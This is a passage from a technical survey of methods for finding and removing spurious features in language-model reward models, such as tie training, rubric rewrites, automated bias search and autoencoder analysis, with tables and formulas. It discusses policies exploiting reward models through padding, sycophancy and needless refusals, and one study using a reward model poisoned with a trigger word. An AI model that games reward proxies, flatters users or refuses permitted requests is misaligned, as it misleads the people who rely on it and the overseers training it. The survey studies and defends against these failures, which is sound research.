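| Before policy optimization | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 |
| InfoRM | 43.7 | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1 |
| Disagreement with a second reward model | 47.6 | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4 |
| Reward model retrained on the policy's exploits | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3 |
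| Detector | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 |

Beigi and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the second reward model to biases that both models learned from the same data. The detector did best on every measure except helpfulness, where it was within a point of the ordinary reward model. But it also had more information, because somebody had chosen a ground truth for each problem. A detector trained on one problem also helped to suppress the others, which is the result most relevant to unnamed features. If this also works for less familiar problems, a developer could name a few failures and catch some that nobody had named.

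IR³ separates the measurement of drift from the judgement about it. It needs only responses from a language model before and after policy optimization. A program learns to pick out the one response that came from the trained model among several from the original. According to the exponential formula, the score that does this best is

$$r(x, y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt},$$

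apart from its scale. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then divides the score into contributions from separate features.

Up to this point, nobody has to say what people want. The reconstructed scores had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the rewards used in training, so the method seems to recover fairly well what training rewarded. To decide which features are spurious, IR³ uses a small set of responses that somebody has already identified as exploiting the reward. For each feature $i$, it computes

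$$H_i = \frac{\bar{H}_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\bar{H}_i$ is the feature's average contribution on those responses, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its contribution on ordinary ones. It flags a feature if $\bar{H}_i$ is positive and $H_i$ is above 2.

Beigi and colleagues report that the flagged features identified exploitative responses with over 90 per cent precision, and that correcting the policy kept its capabilities within 3 per cent of the original. They tested three types of failure, including excessive length and needless refusals, and the method needs examples of each type. The results also depend on which examples are chosen, because features that help a model refuse dangerous requests might be unusually active in a set of needless refusals, and the index could flag them.

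### Which spurious features come to light?

Optimizing a policy is most useful for revealing a spurious feature when increasing that feature soon makes responses worse and someone can tell. This includes cases where a reward model gives high scores to responses unlike any in its training data. It also includes length when judges care about a quality that longer responses tend to have, because a policy can add words without adding that quality. The developer doesn't have to anticipate these features, but does need new judgements, an answer key or a second reward model with different faults to detect them.

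Biases in the judgements themselves are harder to expose. If hurried annotators label the new responses, they will keep preferring longer ones until the responses are too long even for someone who skims. The reward model may then learn to reward the length that most impresses hurried annotators, which could be much longer than a careful reader would want.

Optimization pressure may also fail to expose a spurious feature that doesn't noticeably reduce quality. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee found in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) that when an unwanted trait is correlated with quality in the data, optimization raises both, so there is no drop in quality to reveal the trait. Quirks such as OpenAI's goblins can escape notice because they reduce quality too little to show up in an overall measure. Optimization makes them more frequent, but someone still has to read the responses and object to them.

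Other features stay hidden because the policy cannot yet vary them. A small model may be unable to write a convincing but false proof, so a reward model's tendency to overrate such proofs would not affect the small model's training. The same reward model might fail with a more capable policy.

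## Do ties, rubrics and rewritten answers avoid specifying what is spurious?

Policy optimization exposes a spurious feature only after a reward model has learned it. A developer could instead list beforehand what makes an answer good, or declare certain answers equally good, without having to list biases. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) present CROME, a Google DeepMind method that does both. They say it requires no knowledge of the spurious features.

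### How CROME builds its training data

CROME starts with about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and adds new pairs in six steps:

1. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a question and its two answers. It lists five attributes that matter for judging an answer to that question.
2. For each attribute, it lists five elements of an answer that raise or lower it.
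3. It rewrites the rejected answer to be better on one attribute, or the chosen answer to be worse on one, with instructions to leave everything else alone. Each rewrite forms a pair with the answer it came from, and the better version counts as chosen.
4. A language model checks whether the rewrite changed the intended attribute and nothing else.
5. The program takes two answers to the same question, original or rewritten, places them under an unrelated question and labels them a tie.
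6. An ordinary reward model, trained only on the original pairs, predicts the label of every new pair. CROME keeps a pair if the predicted probability is more than 0.2 away from the label, with a tie counting as 0.5.

One question in the dataset asks for a table showing two possible causes of global warming. Gemini selected five attributes for it: accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. It made the chosen answer less accurate by writing that greenhouse gases brighten the sky. It worsened the format by running the table's contents together as ordinary text.

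The final training set is about 3.5 times as large as the original. Training minimizes

$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\; -\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the scores of two tied answers and $\lambda$ is 1. The second sum is smallest when tied answers have the same score.

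Srivastava and colleagues compare CROME with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, the 2024 method of Liu and colleagues, which also uses ties. They report gains over RRM on RewardBench of up to 5.4 points on average, 13.2 on safety and 7.2 on reasoning. The averages over three training runs are slightly lower. The table gives these averages for a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that reads both answers together and predicts the winner:

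| Test (accuracy, %) | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Hard chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| reWordBench | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |

reWordBench applies changes that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrases, misspellings and irrelevant code, to the pairs in RewardBench. It was not public, so the researchers rebuilt it from its description. CROME's advantage there is good evidence that it relies less on surface features. Its accuracy on new pairs from UltraFeedback is slightly below that of the ordinary model, which is what one would expect if it had given up some features that predicted those labels.

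The gains were less uniform with a Bradley–Terry reward model on the same base. CROME beat RRM by 2.0 points on average but scored 3.3 points lower on hard chat.

The researchers also used the reward models to choose the best of 32 answers to each RewardBench prompt. GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice in 44.8 per cent of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 21.9 per cent; the rest were ties. But the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to focus on content over writing style, formatting, length and politeness, unless these affected clarity or usefulness. They therefore named several spurious features to the judge, although they had named none to the reward model.

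The CROME paper acknowledges four limits. Its theory is idealized, the many calls to a language model are expensive, and rewrites may change more than the intended attribute. The paper also leaves open whether CROME would resist a spurious feature very different from anything in its new pairs.

### What the rubric specifies

The five attributes amount to a rubric, and a rubric implies a judgment about features that might be spurious. Srivastava and colleagues give length and formatting as typical spurious features, yet Gemini listed conciseness and format as genuine for the question about global warming. Listing format seems reasonable when someone has asked for a table, but listing conciseness gives CROME an instruction about length. To worsen conciseness, Gemini padded the chosen answer with repetition, and CROME's rule makes the padded version the loser, so Gemini identified padding as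 a fault and nobody at Google had to.

The same rewrite shows how a rubric can penalize something people want. Gemini's padded answer begins "Sure, I can definitely help you with that!", so the losing answer is also the friendlier one. Politeness is not among the five attributes, and the paper's appendix lists it as spurious. Many people would disagree, at least about a chatbot that talks to customers.

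Some of Gemini's other choices are doubtful. It lists omitting essential details as a way to improve conciseness. When it made the rejected answer more concise, it dropped the table's headings, and the rewrite failed the automatic check. The check can detect a bad rewrite, but because it uses the same rubric, it cannot detect attributes that the rubric wrongly includes or omits.

The prompt for the elements of each attribute also shows Gemini which answer was accepted and which was rejected, with a warning not to restrict the analysis to these examples. If annotators chose an answer because it was long, Gemini could explain the choice differently, for example by saying that specific examples make an answer more complete. The length bias would then enter the rubric as a genuine feature.

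CROME's advantage over RRM also depends partly on which language model writes the rubrics and rewrites. When the researchers replaced Gemini with Gemma 3, a weaker open model with 27 billion parameters, the advantage on RewardBench fell by about half, from 5.3 to 2.6 points. Srivastava and colleagues reasonably see the remaining advantage as a sign that the method's strength goes beyond the language model's knowledge.

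### Why rewrites need ties

Rewriting an answer to change one attribute does not by itself remove a length bias. If a rewrite corrects an error and leaves the length unchanged, the resulting pair is evidence that accuracy matters but not evidence about length, and the original pairs still favor longer answers.

Srivastava and colleagues prove a theorem that seems more encouraging. If each rewrite changes one genuine attribute and no spurious ones, a regression can recover the true reward with an error that depends only weakly on the number of spurious features. But the regression uses only rewritten pairs and picks the solution with the smallest total weight. Spurious features never differ within those pairs, so giving them any weight would add to the total without improving the fit, and they get zero weight. CROME's loss has no term favoring small weights, and CROME also trains on the original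 pairs.

Real rewrites also change spurious features, as the paper points out. For example, making an answer more complete usually makes it longer. In the researchers' tests, every version of CROME with some kind of tie did better than rewrites alone.

### Ties under an unrelated question

RRM introduced the unrelated question for a similar purpose. Liu and colleagues divide what influences a choice into a signal that depends on the prompt and artifacts that depend only on the responses. They then mix prompts and responses from different examples and label the results by rule:

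- If both responses belong to the prompt, the original winner wins.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins, even if it lost its original comparison.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, they tie.

In their own tests, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent. A language model trained with the resulting reward model had a length-corrected win rate of 52.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.5 per cent when trained with an ordinary reward model.

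No person has to inspect these ties, and no rule mentions length. What the rules do specify is that a feature is spurious if its value doesn't depend on the question. That is often right about padding. But it misclassifies some features in both directions:

| Feature | Does its value depend on the question? | Would most people want it rewarded? | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | No | No | Spurious |
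| Matching a requested length | Yes | Yes | Genuine |
| Courtesy and clear writing | No | Yes | Spurious |
| Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief | Yes | No | Genuine |

Suppose two answers about the South African president, one polite and one insulting, are placed under a question about boiling an egg. Both are useless, but someone who had to receive one would choose the polite one, and the tie label wrongly treats them as equally good. Ties can also fail to discourage a spurious feature such as sycophancy. An answer that flatters a user's opinion on one topic no longer flatters anyone when it appears under another question, so the tie provides little information about whether to reward flattery.

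How much a reward model loses depends on how it represents these features. Suppose the score is a sum of two parts, one for how well the answer fits the question and one for everything else. Under an unrelated question, the fit is close to zero for both answers, so the tie pushes the other parts towards equality. Padding and courtesy then lose influence together. But a neural network can also learn

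$$r(x,y) = g(x,y)\,\big(w_a\,a(x,y) + w_\ell\,\ell(y)\big),$$

where $a$ measures accuracy, $\ell$ measures length, and $g$ is 1 if the answer is relevant and 0 if it is not. This model scores every irrelevant answer at zero, so it satisfies all the ties while rewarding length in relevant answers exactly as before. Srivastava and colleagues describe something close to this when they write that the ties teach a model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant. A model that fits that description still rewards bullet points. It could still reward courtesy for the same reason, so the ties offer no setting that keeps courtesy and drops padding.

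Ties under the original question close this gap. In one version, the researchers rewrote the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen one while keeping its own style, and labelled the two a tie. This version did best on reWordBench, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. But rewriting the answer requires a language model to make the two equal in content, and the researchers found the match was imperfect.

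The evidence on whether ties suppress harmlessness is mixed. CROME improved safety accuracy over the ordinary reward model by 8 to 15 points in all six combinations of base model and reward model design. RRM, which has no rewrites, raised it in four combinations and lowered it in two, by 2.8 and 0.1 points. RRM's second rule, under which a harmful answer to a dangerous request beats a harmless answer to a different question, may explain the larger fall. CROME's rewrites may have offset such effects. RewardBench's safety questions also largely test whether to refuse a request, which depends on the request, so they don't show what happens to the kind of harmlessness that any reader would want whatever the question.

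None of CROME's tests measures courtesy or clear writing separately, and the instructions to GPT-4 made a loss of courtesy hard to detect. CROME did worse than the ordinary reward model on the easier chat questions in all six combinations, by 0.3 to 1.5 points. This is a small sign of such a loss, but many things could explain a difference that small. A direct test would score polite and rude versions of the same correct answer and check whether the gap shrinks when a developer adds the ties.

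### Why random labels shrink only what differs

Moya and colleagues propose tie training as a remedy for spurious weight that remains even with unlimited data. Someone finds or makes two responses that are tied, meaning equally good under the original question, and picks one at random to label as chosen. The pair goes into the training set like any other, and the loss stays the same.

A reward model can learn from random labels. Suppose it gives length a weight of 1.73, as in the numerical example, and the tied responses differ only in length. The model gives the longer one an 85 per cent chance of winning. If the random label favours the longer response, the error is 0.15 and training raises the weight a little. If it favours the shorter one, the error is 0.85 and training lowers the weight a lot. On average, the weight falls until it reaches zero, where the increases and decreases cancel.

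In general, let $d$ be the difference between the features of two tied responses and $m = w^{\top}d$ the difference between their scores. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss and its gradient are

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{m}{2}\right)d.$$

The gradient points along $d$, so it is zero for every feature on which the responses agree. A tie between equally accurate responses therefore does not directly reduce the weight on accuracy.

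Adding such ties to the pairs in the numerical example gives these weights:

| Ties as a share of all training pairs | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Chance that a short accurate response beats a long inaccurate one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.73 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 1.01 | 1.42 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The weight on accuracy moves a little because the model has to refit the original pairs as length loses influence.

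Moya and colleagues derive a simple limit for the case where score differences are small and spurious features vary equally in every direction. If a share $\alpha$ of the pairs are ordinary and the rest are ties, the spurious weights shrink to at most

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of their former size. Here $\lambda_0$ and $\sigma^2$ are the average squared differences in spurious features within ordinary pairs and within ties. With 30 per cent ties that differ as much as ordinary pairs do, the limit is 70 per cent. If the squared differences are five times as large, it is 32 per cent. A developer therefore gains more from ties between responses that look very different.

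The experiments support this. In the invented hotel comparisons, ties raised accuracy from 74.0 to 82.9 per cent when irrelevant attributes such as lobby size no longer correlated with quality, and from 64.2 to 86.7 per cent when the correlation was reversed. Accuracy on hotels like those in the training data stayed at 92 per cent. In the experiment with small neural networks, adding more ordinary pairs had left accuracy at about 25 per cent on data with the correlation reversed. Making a quarter of the pairs ties raised it to about 70 per cent. The ties had little effect when the training set was small.

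Moya and colleagues say that their method does not require anyone to identify the spurious features. This is true of the training step, but to build the ties in these experiments, they paired hotels of nearly equal value that differed as much as possible in the irrelevant attributes, which required knowing which attributes were irrelevant. They call building ties at scale an open problem. One of their suggestions is to borrow responses from other prompts, as RRM does, but this has the same difficulty with courtesy.

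A judge who compares whole responses could supply ties without any such list. Suppose the judge declares two explanations equally good, and only one mentions goblins. Training on that tie lowers the weight on goblins, even though nobody had thought of goblins as a bias. But ties collected this way contain few examples of rare features. If 1 per cent of responses mention goblins, only about 20 of every 1,000 random ties pair a response that mentions them with one that doesn't.

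### Choosing among ties

Since many ties have little effect, Moya and colleagues propose in *Selective Tie Learning* that developers choose ties by the size of the score difference $m$ that an ordinarily trained model gives the two responses. If the model already scores them equally, training on the tie changes nothing. If the differences between tied responses follow a particular normal distribution, the expected reduction in reliance on spurious features is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, so the best ties are those with the largest score difference in either direction.

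The ranking uses only the model's own scores, so nobody has to name the spurious features. It also reduces the amount of data needed. On hotels with reversed correlations, a small language model reached 92.1 per cent accuracy with 500 ties selected this way, compared with 74.6 per cent with 500 random ties. In a second task, the safer of two responses was always the better one. The researchers inserted emojis so that safer responses usually had more of them in training but fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4 per cent with selected ties and 59.3 per cent with random ties.

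The researchers made the ties by replacing the seven irrelevant fields in a hotel's description or deleting every emoji from a response, so they had specified which features were spurious before the ranking began.

Ranking by score difference could also select the wrong ties if the pool contains mistakes. Suppose a rewrite was meant only to shorten an accurate response but also removed the fact that made it accurate. In the numerical example, the model's scores for the two responses differ by 2.83, compared with 1.73 for a rewrite that only shortened the response. The false tie ranks higher, and training on it lowers the weights on both accuracy and length. CROME's filter has a similar weakness because it keeps only ties on which an ordinary reward model has a clear preference. That preference may reflect a bias or a real difference that the person or program making the tie missed. Moya and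 colleagues leave the construction of reliable ties to future work.

### The standard behind a tie

Training on ties, even carefully made ones, can at best bring a reward model to the standard of the person who declares them. Suppose a judge rates quality as a weighted sum of features, with weights $v$. She declares two responses equal when the difference in their features, $d$, satisfies $v^{\top}d = 0$. If her ties vary in enough ways, the only reward models that score every tied pair equally have weights proportional to $v$.

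This can still be a large improvement. In the numerical example, hurried judges produced a weight on length about 1.6 times the weight on accuracy. A judge who reads carefully might give length only a fifth of the weight she gives accuracy. With enough of her ties, the reward model's ratio would move from 1.6 towards 0.2. Her ties would not push it to zero, because when she declares a longer but slightly less accurate response equal to a shorter, more accurate one, training on that tie teaches the model to let the extra length make up for the lost accuracy.

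The ties also determine which feature is spurious, which the preference pairs alone do not. Suppose two developers have the same preference pairs and differ only in the ties they add. One labels equally accurate responses of different length as ties, which lowers the reward model's weight on length. The other thinks people want thoroughness and labels equally long responses of different accuracy as ties, which lowers the weight on accuracy. A rubric works the same way. If Gemini had listed thoroughness instead of accuracy, CROME's rewrites would have trained the reward model to favor thoroughness.

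These methods therefore still require a judgement about what people want. The developer states what is genuine, or which answers are equally good, and that determines which features are spurious. With unrelated questions, the developer states the judgement as a general rule, which saves the most labour but gives the least control over individual features.

### When this is easier than naming biases

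A rubric takes less work to write than a list of biases when the genuine features are few and easy to check. CROME's causal model assumes that an answer has far fewer genuine attributes than spurious ones. This is plausible for a mathematics problem, where correctness matters most and a wrong solution can look impressive in many ways. It is less plausible for conversation. Someone who lists accuracy, relevance and completeness may forget courtesy or humour, and a method that treats everything outside the list as spurious will then tend to remove them.

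Ties suit cases where people can recognize equal quality but would struggle to explain it. A bilingual reader may see that two translations are equally good without being able to list the stylistic habits that a reward model might have picked up from one of them. Ties also let a developer use careful judges where they have the most effect. A company could collect 100,000 ordinary choices from people in a hurry and pay experts to confirm a few thousand ties.

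Naming a familiar bias that a program can measure probably takes less work than using ties to remove it. Counting words is easy, while making and checking thousands of pairs of equally good answers that differ in length takes a great deal of work. A named bias is also easier to dispute. If a developer announces a penalty on length, a lawyer who needs detailed memoranda can object to it. The same decision made through thousands of ties is harder to see, because each tie records only that a person or language model thought two answers were equally good.

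## Can a program list the suspicious features and leave only the verdict to people?

A developer has to find a bias before naming it openly, and software can do much of the searching. A program can propose features that seem to raise a reward model's score, test each one by editing responses, and list the results. A person or a second model then decides which of the listed features are spurious. The developer doesn't have to think of goblins in advance but still has to recognize them as a problem when they appear on the list.

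A program can find out whether a feature drives the score without knowing what people want. It adds the feature to a response and checks whether the reward model's score rises. But to call the feature spurious, somebody has to decide that the intended standard does not reward it. In the numerical example, a program would list both length and accuracy, whichever account is true.

### Explanations tested by editing

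He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to explain a reward model's scores. The method has four steps:

1. The explainer reads a prompt and two responses, and writes short descriptions of what the higher-scoring response does more of, such as answering the question before giving context.
2. Another language model edits that behaviour into the lower-scoring response and out of the higher-scoring one, with instructions to leave everything else alone.
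3. The reward model scores the edited responses. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it.
4. Further training teaches the explainer to prefer explanations that pass.

After this training, 38 to 48 per cent of explanations passed, depending on the models involved. The rate was 35 to 38 per cent for GPT-4o without such training, and 19 to 23 per cent for an older method that picks from a fixed list of attributes. Any change in the right direction counts, however small, so about a quarter of explanations would pass if the edits moved scores up or down at random. So some explanations probably passed by chance.

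The edits can also change more than they should. One prompt asks why cattle can fly, and one response is confused about whether cattle have wings. When the editor added a first sentence saying that cattle cannot fly, its score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. He and colleagues give this as an example of a preference for direct answers, but the edit also added a clear, correct statement that the response had lacked.

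To look for biases, they took 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, a public reward model, and arrived at six candidates:

- padding
- polished or technical wording
- repeating the user's own context
- adding topics beyond the question
- more decisive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

GPT-4o then wrote these behaviours into rejected responses, so that the worse response in each pair had the suspect feature. The researchers retrained the reward model on these pairs, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. They did the same for two other reward models, with a separate search for each. As a control, they also trained each model on the same total number of ordinary pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent before retraining, with ordinary pairs only, and with the targeted pairs:

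| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork (Qwen3, 1.7B) | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

The first two benchmarks test resistance to biases, and the third tests general ability to judge answers. On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced 60 to 70 per cent of the improvement. The targeted pairs added 2.5 to 5.3 points on the two bias benchmarks for FsfairX and RM-Mistral, but less than half a point for Skywork, which started with higher scores. In RewardHackBench's surface-feature category, RM-Mistral scored lower with targeted pairs (83.3 per cent) than with ordinary ones (86.4 per cent).

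### Who decided that the six were biases?

He and colleagues say they reviewed all AI-assisted material by hand, but in the procedure itself, people supply only the original preference labels. An explanation becomes a candidate bias if it passes the editing test and comes from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with the human choice. GPT-5.5 then merges the candidates and filters out those that don't look like biases. Finally, GPT-4o checks that the chosen response in each new training pair is still better in substance than the rewritten one.

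In the numerical example, disagreement with human labels cannot identify the spurious feature. The reward model scores the longer response higher in every pair, so it disagrees with the judge in the 15 per cent of pairs where the judge chose the shorter one. Length is a candidate spurious feature in all of these pairs, even under the length account, where it is the genuine feature. In a quarter of them the longer response is also more accurate, so accuracy becomes a candidate too. GPT-5.5 would have to choose between length and accuracy by its own standard of quality. If judges always chose the longer response, the reward model would never disagree with them, and length would not become a candidate.

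The search also had some help, although He and colleagues describe it as free of predefined bias categories and the explainer does write its descriptions freely. The prompt that GPT-4o used to write the first training examples lists several possible shortcuts, including unnecessary length, prestigious language and confidence. Three of the six candidates closely match shortcuts in that prompt. About a fifth of the training examples also came from two datasets built around known weaknesses of reward models.

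Some of the verdicts are open to dispute. To illustrate the six behaviours, He and colleagues use a question about a program that should be around 70 per cent accurate, varying by about two points between runs. The original answer is "around 70%". The version with precise uncertainty adds a confidence level of 80 to 90 per cent, which has no basis in the question, so it should be rated lower. But a user might well want an answer that mentions the two-point variation. Since more decisive wording is also on the list, the new training pairs discourage both confident wording and statements of how uncertain the answer is.

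### Patterns that a computer can count

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) first searches for patterns in the data. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and writes each suspicious pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as a check for whether a response has more than 300 words. The program runs this code on every example. It keeps a pattern if the association with the label is statistically significant and appears again in examples it had set aside. For text classifiers, a later stage edits the pattern out and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

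Ravuru and Srivastava applied the search, without the editing stage, to RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferences in six parts. The last column below follows from the odds ratios they report:

| Part | Pattern in the response | Chosen when present (%) | Chosen when absent (%, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | 18 | 58 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | 19 | 59 |
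| Safety | Apologetic language | 89 | 24 |
| Mathematics | "let me help you solve this step by step" | 86 | 21 |
| Factuality | Section headers | 47 | 24 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | 16 | 28 |

They say the program recovered known reward-model biases without being told to look for them. This is mostly fair, since the prompt mentions text length as an example of a pattern but doesn't mention bullet points, headers or apologies. However, the test didn't use a reward model, so the table describes patterns in the benchmark's labels, which a reward model may not rely on. In a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the pattern with the highest odds ratio had no significant effect on either classifier they tested.

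The language model is prompted for patterns that are irrelevant to the task, so it has already classified everything it proposes as irrelevant. Under the broader formal definition in *UNMASK*, an attribute is spurious if knowing it changes the probability of a label. By that definition, accuracy is spurious in the numerical example, because it raises a response's chance of being chosen from 50 to 75 per cent.

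As a result, the lists include features that people may well want. The strongest pattern in the safety part is refusing a request for personal information. Every such refusal in the held-out data was the chosen response, probably because refusing was right. In the Ties part, responses that named one of the Harry Potter houses won more often. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to annotation noise, but if a question asked for the name of a house, the program had found the correct answers.

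The editing stage does not settle such cases. In Ravuru and Srivastava's study of a toxic-comment classifier, the program listed derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid". Editing them out lowered the classifier's probability of toxicity by about 67 percentage points, the largest effect of any pattern. The drop shows that the classifier relied on insults, but insults are a good reason to call a comment toxic.

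### What "meaning-preserving" assumes

A third approach looks for suspicious features inside the reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, which, as in IR³, splits a model's internal activations into separate features. The researchers took pairs of responses that a reward model had ranked correctly and made small changes that reversed the ranking. In some pairs, GPT-4o reworded the phrases that most affected the score. In others, the researchers added a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one. They also tested a deliberately poisoned reward model, which changed its preference whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt.

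They then trained a classifier to tell the altered pairs from the originals. On Anthropic's dataset of harmlessness comparisons, it recognized reworded pairs with 92 to 95 per cent accuracy from the autoencoder's features, compared with 51 to 56 per cent from the raw activations. Repairing the scores was harder. For a reward model built on Llama, a learned correction restored the right order in 81.3 per cent of the pairs with added phrases but only 20.5 per cent of the reworded ones. Suppressing the suspicious features restored 29.5 per cent of the reworded pairs, but it lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 87.0 to 81.4 per cent. In a model built on Qwen, suppressing them lowered accuracy on the same benchmark from 83.0 to 59.6 per cent.

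The method needs examples of changes that should make no difference, though it does not need a name for each suspicious feature. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* defines a change as meaning-preserving if the responses keep their substantive content and people still prefer the same one. Applying this definition requires knowing what people prefer, which is what the reward model was supposed to learn.

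In one of the paper's examples, an added phrase warns that the response may be harmful or misleading. The researchers treat the content as unchanged, but a reader who cannot check the facts could reasonably trust the response less. In another example, someone says they feel better when drunk. The reworded reply gives much the same advice but opens with "Wow" and describes alcohol as the person's "go-to for unwinding". Anyone who thinks tone matters in such a conversation would not consider the replies equivalent. The edits in *RewardExplainer* and *UNMASK* rest on similar assumptions, because a language model has to decide what else in the text must stay the same.

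### How much work is left for people?

Ravuru and Srivastava put the cost of a full run on their sentence task, including the edits, at $9.54 in language model fees. On RewardBench 2, the program found 426 significant patterns across the six parts. A person who spent five minutes on each, reading some examples and deciding whether the pattern should count, would need about 36 hours. Limiting the list to the ten strongest patterns in each part would leave 37, which would take about three hours to review. By comparison, labelling 100,000 preference pairs at a minute each would take nearly 1,700 hours.

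Someone should also check the edits. A reviewer who examined 100 of the edits in *UNMASK* found that 94 kept the correct label. For RM-Mistral, He and colleagues' final set contained 775 targeted pairs, which a person could read in about 13 hours at a minute each.

Reviewers need to take more care during these hours than in ordinary labelling, because one mistaken verdict about apologies would affect every refusal. The verdicts also depend on the task. Headers are associated with winning in the factuality part of RewardBench 2, while bullet points are associated with losing in the focus part. *BiasReducer* (2026) addresses this with a method that chooses which features to correct for each new dataset, and by how much, but only from a predefined list.

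A second model can give the verdicts with almost no human effort, but the standard for what counts as spurious is then that model's, as it is when language models write rubrics. Verdicts are easiest to reach on questions with known answers. Fein and colleagues looked for biases mainly on reasoning and knowledge questions of this kind, so they could check whether a bias led the reward model to prefer wrong answers.

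### What the search can miss

Fifty pairs are too few to find rare features. Suppose a reward model agrees with people on 80 per cent of pairs. Only the ten pairs on which they disagree can then yield a candidate bias. If 1 per cent of responses mention goblins, the chance that at least one of the ten higher-scoring responses mentions them is about one in ten. *UNMASK* can count a word across thousands of responses, but only after a language model has proposed that word. The language model receives 40 examples at a time and returns at most five patterns, so it will tend to propose the most noticeable ones.

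Some features are also hard to write as code. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their program cannot find biases of topic or style that no simple test captures. None of the 95 candidate patterns survived in the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, and the researchers cannot tell whether that part has no surface patterns or has some that their tests cannot express. Flattery is probably hard to write as code too, because it depends on what the user believes as well as on the words in the response.

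All three methods examine responses that already exist. Policy optimization can produce features that were absent from those responses, so a developer would have to repeat both the search and the human review as the policy changes.

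## What happens to features that are partly genuine?

A person reviewing a list of suspicious features can mark each one as genuine or spurious, but neither label fits a feature that people want only sometimes or only up to a point. Length, agreement with the user, formatting and hedging are all like this. Numbered steps and bold type help in a recipe but would look odd in a letter of condolence. A warning to check recent sources is useful when an answer names the current president, since that may be out of date, but pointless when it gives the boiling point of water.

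A reward model should give partly genuine features some weight. The error is in the size of the weight, or in using the same weight everywhere.

### The excess weight

Let $v$ be the weight that the intended standard gives to length, and $w$ the weight that the reward model has learned. The excess is

$$e = w - v.$$

Removing length sets its learned weight $w$ to zero, which changes the error from $w - v$ to $-v$, where $v$ is the true weight. This makes the error larger in magnitude if the true weight is large enough.

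In the numerical example, the learned weights are 1.10 on accuracy and 1.73 on length. Suppose the weight on accuracy is correct, and the two responses in a pair differ in accuracy and length by independent, normally distributed amounts with equal spread. The share of pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly is then

$$\frac{1}{180^\circ}\,\Big|\arctan\frac{w}{1.10} - \arctan\frac{v}{1.10}\Big|.$$

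| True weight on length | Excess | Ranked wrongly if left alone (%) | Ranked wrongly with the weight at zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 1.51 | 25.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.60 | 1.13 | 16.1 | 15.9 |
| 1.00 | 0.73 | 8.5 | 23.5 |
| 1.50 | 0.23 | 2.1 | 29.9 |

If careful readers would give length a weight of 1.00, removing it nearly triples the errors. Removing length and keeping its learned weight produce the same number of errors when the true weight is about 0.60, roughly a third of the learned one. A developer who doesn't know the true weight therefore can't tell whether removal would help, even if the learned weight is certainly too large.

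When people want a feature only up to some amount, the right weight also changes during policy optimization. Suppose an answer of $L$ hundred words is worth $2L - L^2/2$ points to a reader, so extra words help up to 200 and hurt after that. Among answers of about 100 words, each further hundred adds about one point, and a reward model trained on such answers may learn exactly that weight. Once the policy writes 300 words, a further hundred lowers the value by about a point. The excess weight on length has then grown from zero to two points per hundred words, although the reward model is the same.

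### Measuring the excess against people's choices

One way to measure an excess is to compare a reward model with people on pairs that differ mainly in one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to tone the feature down, so both versions were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided.

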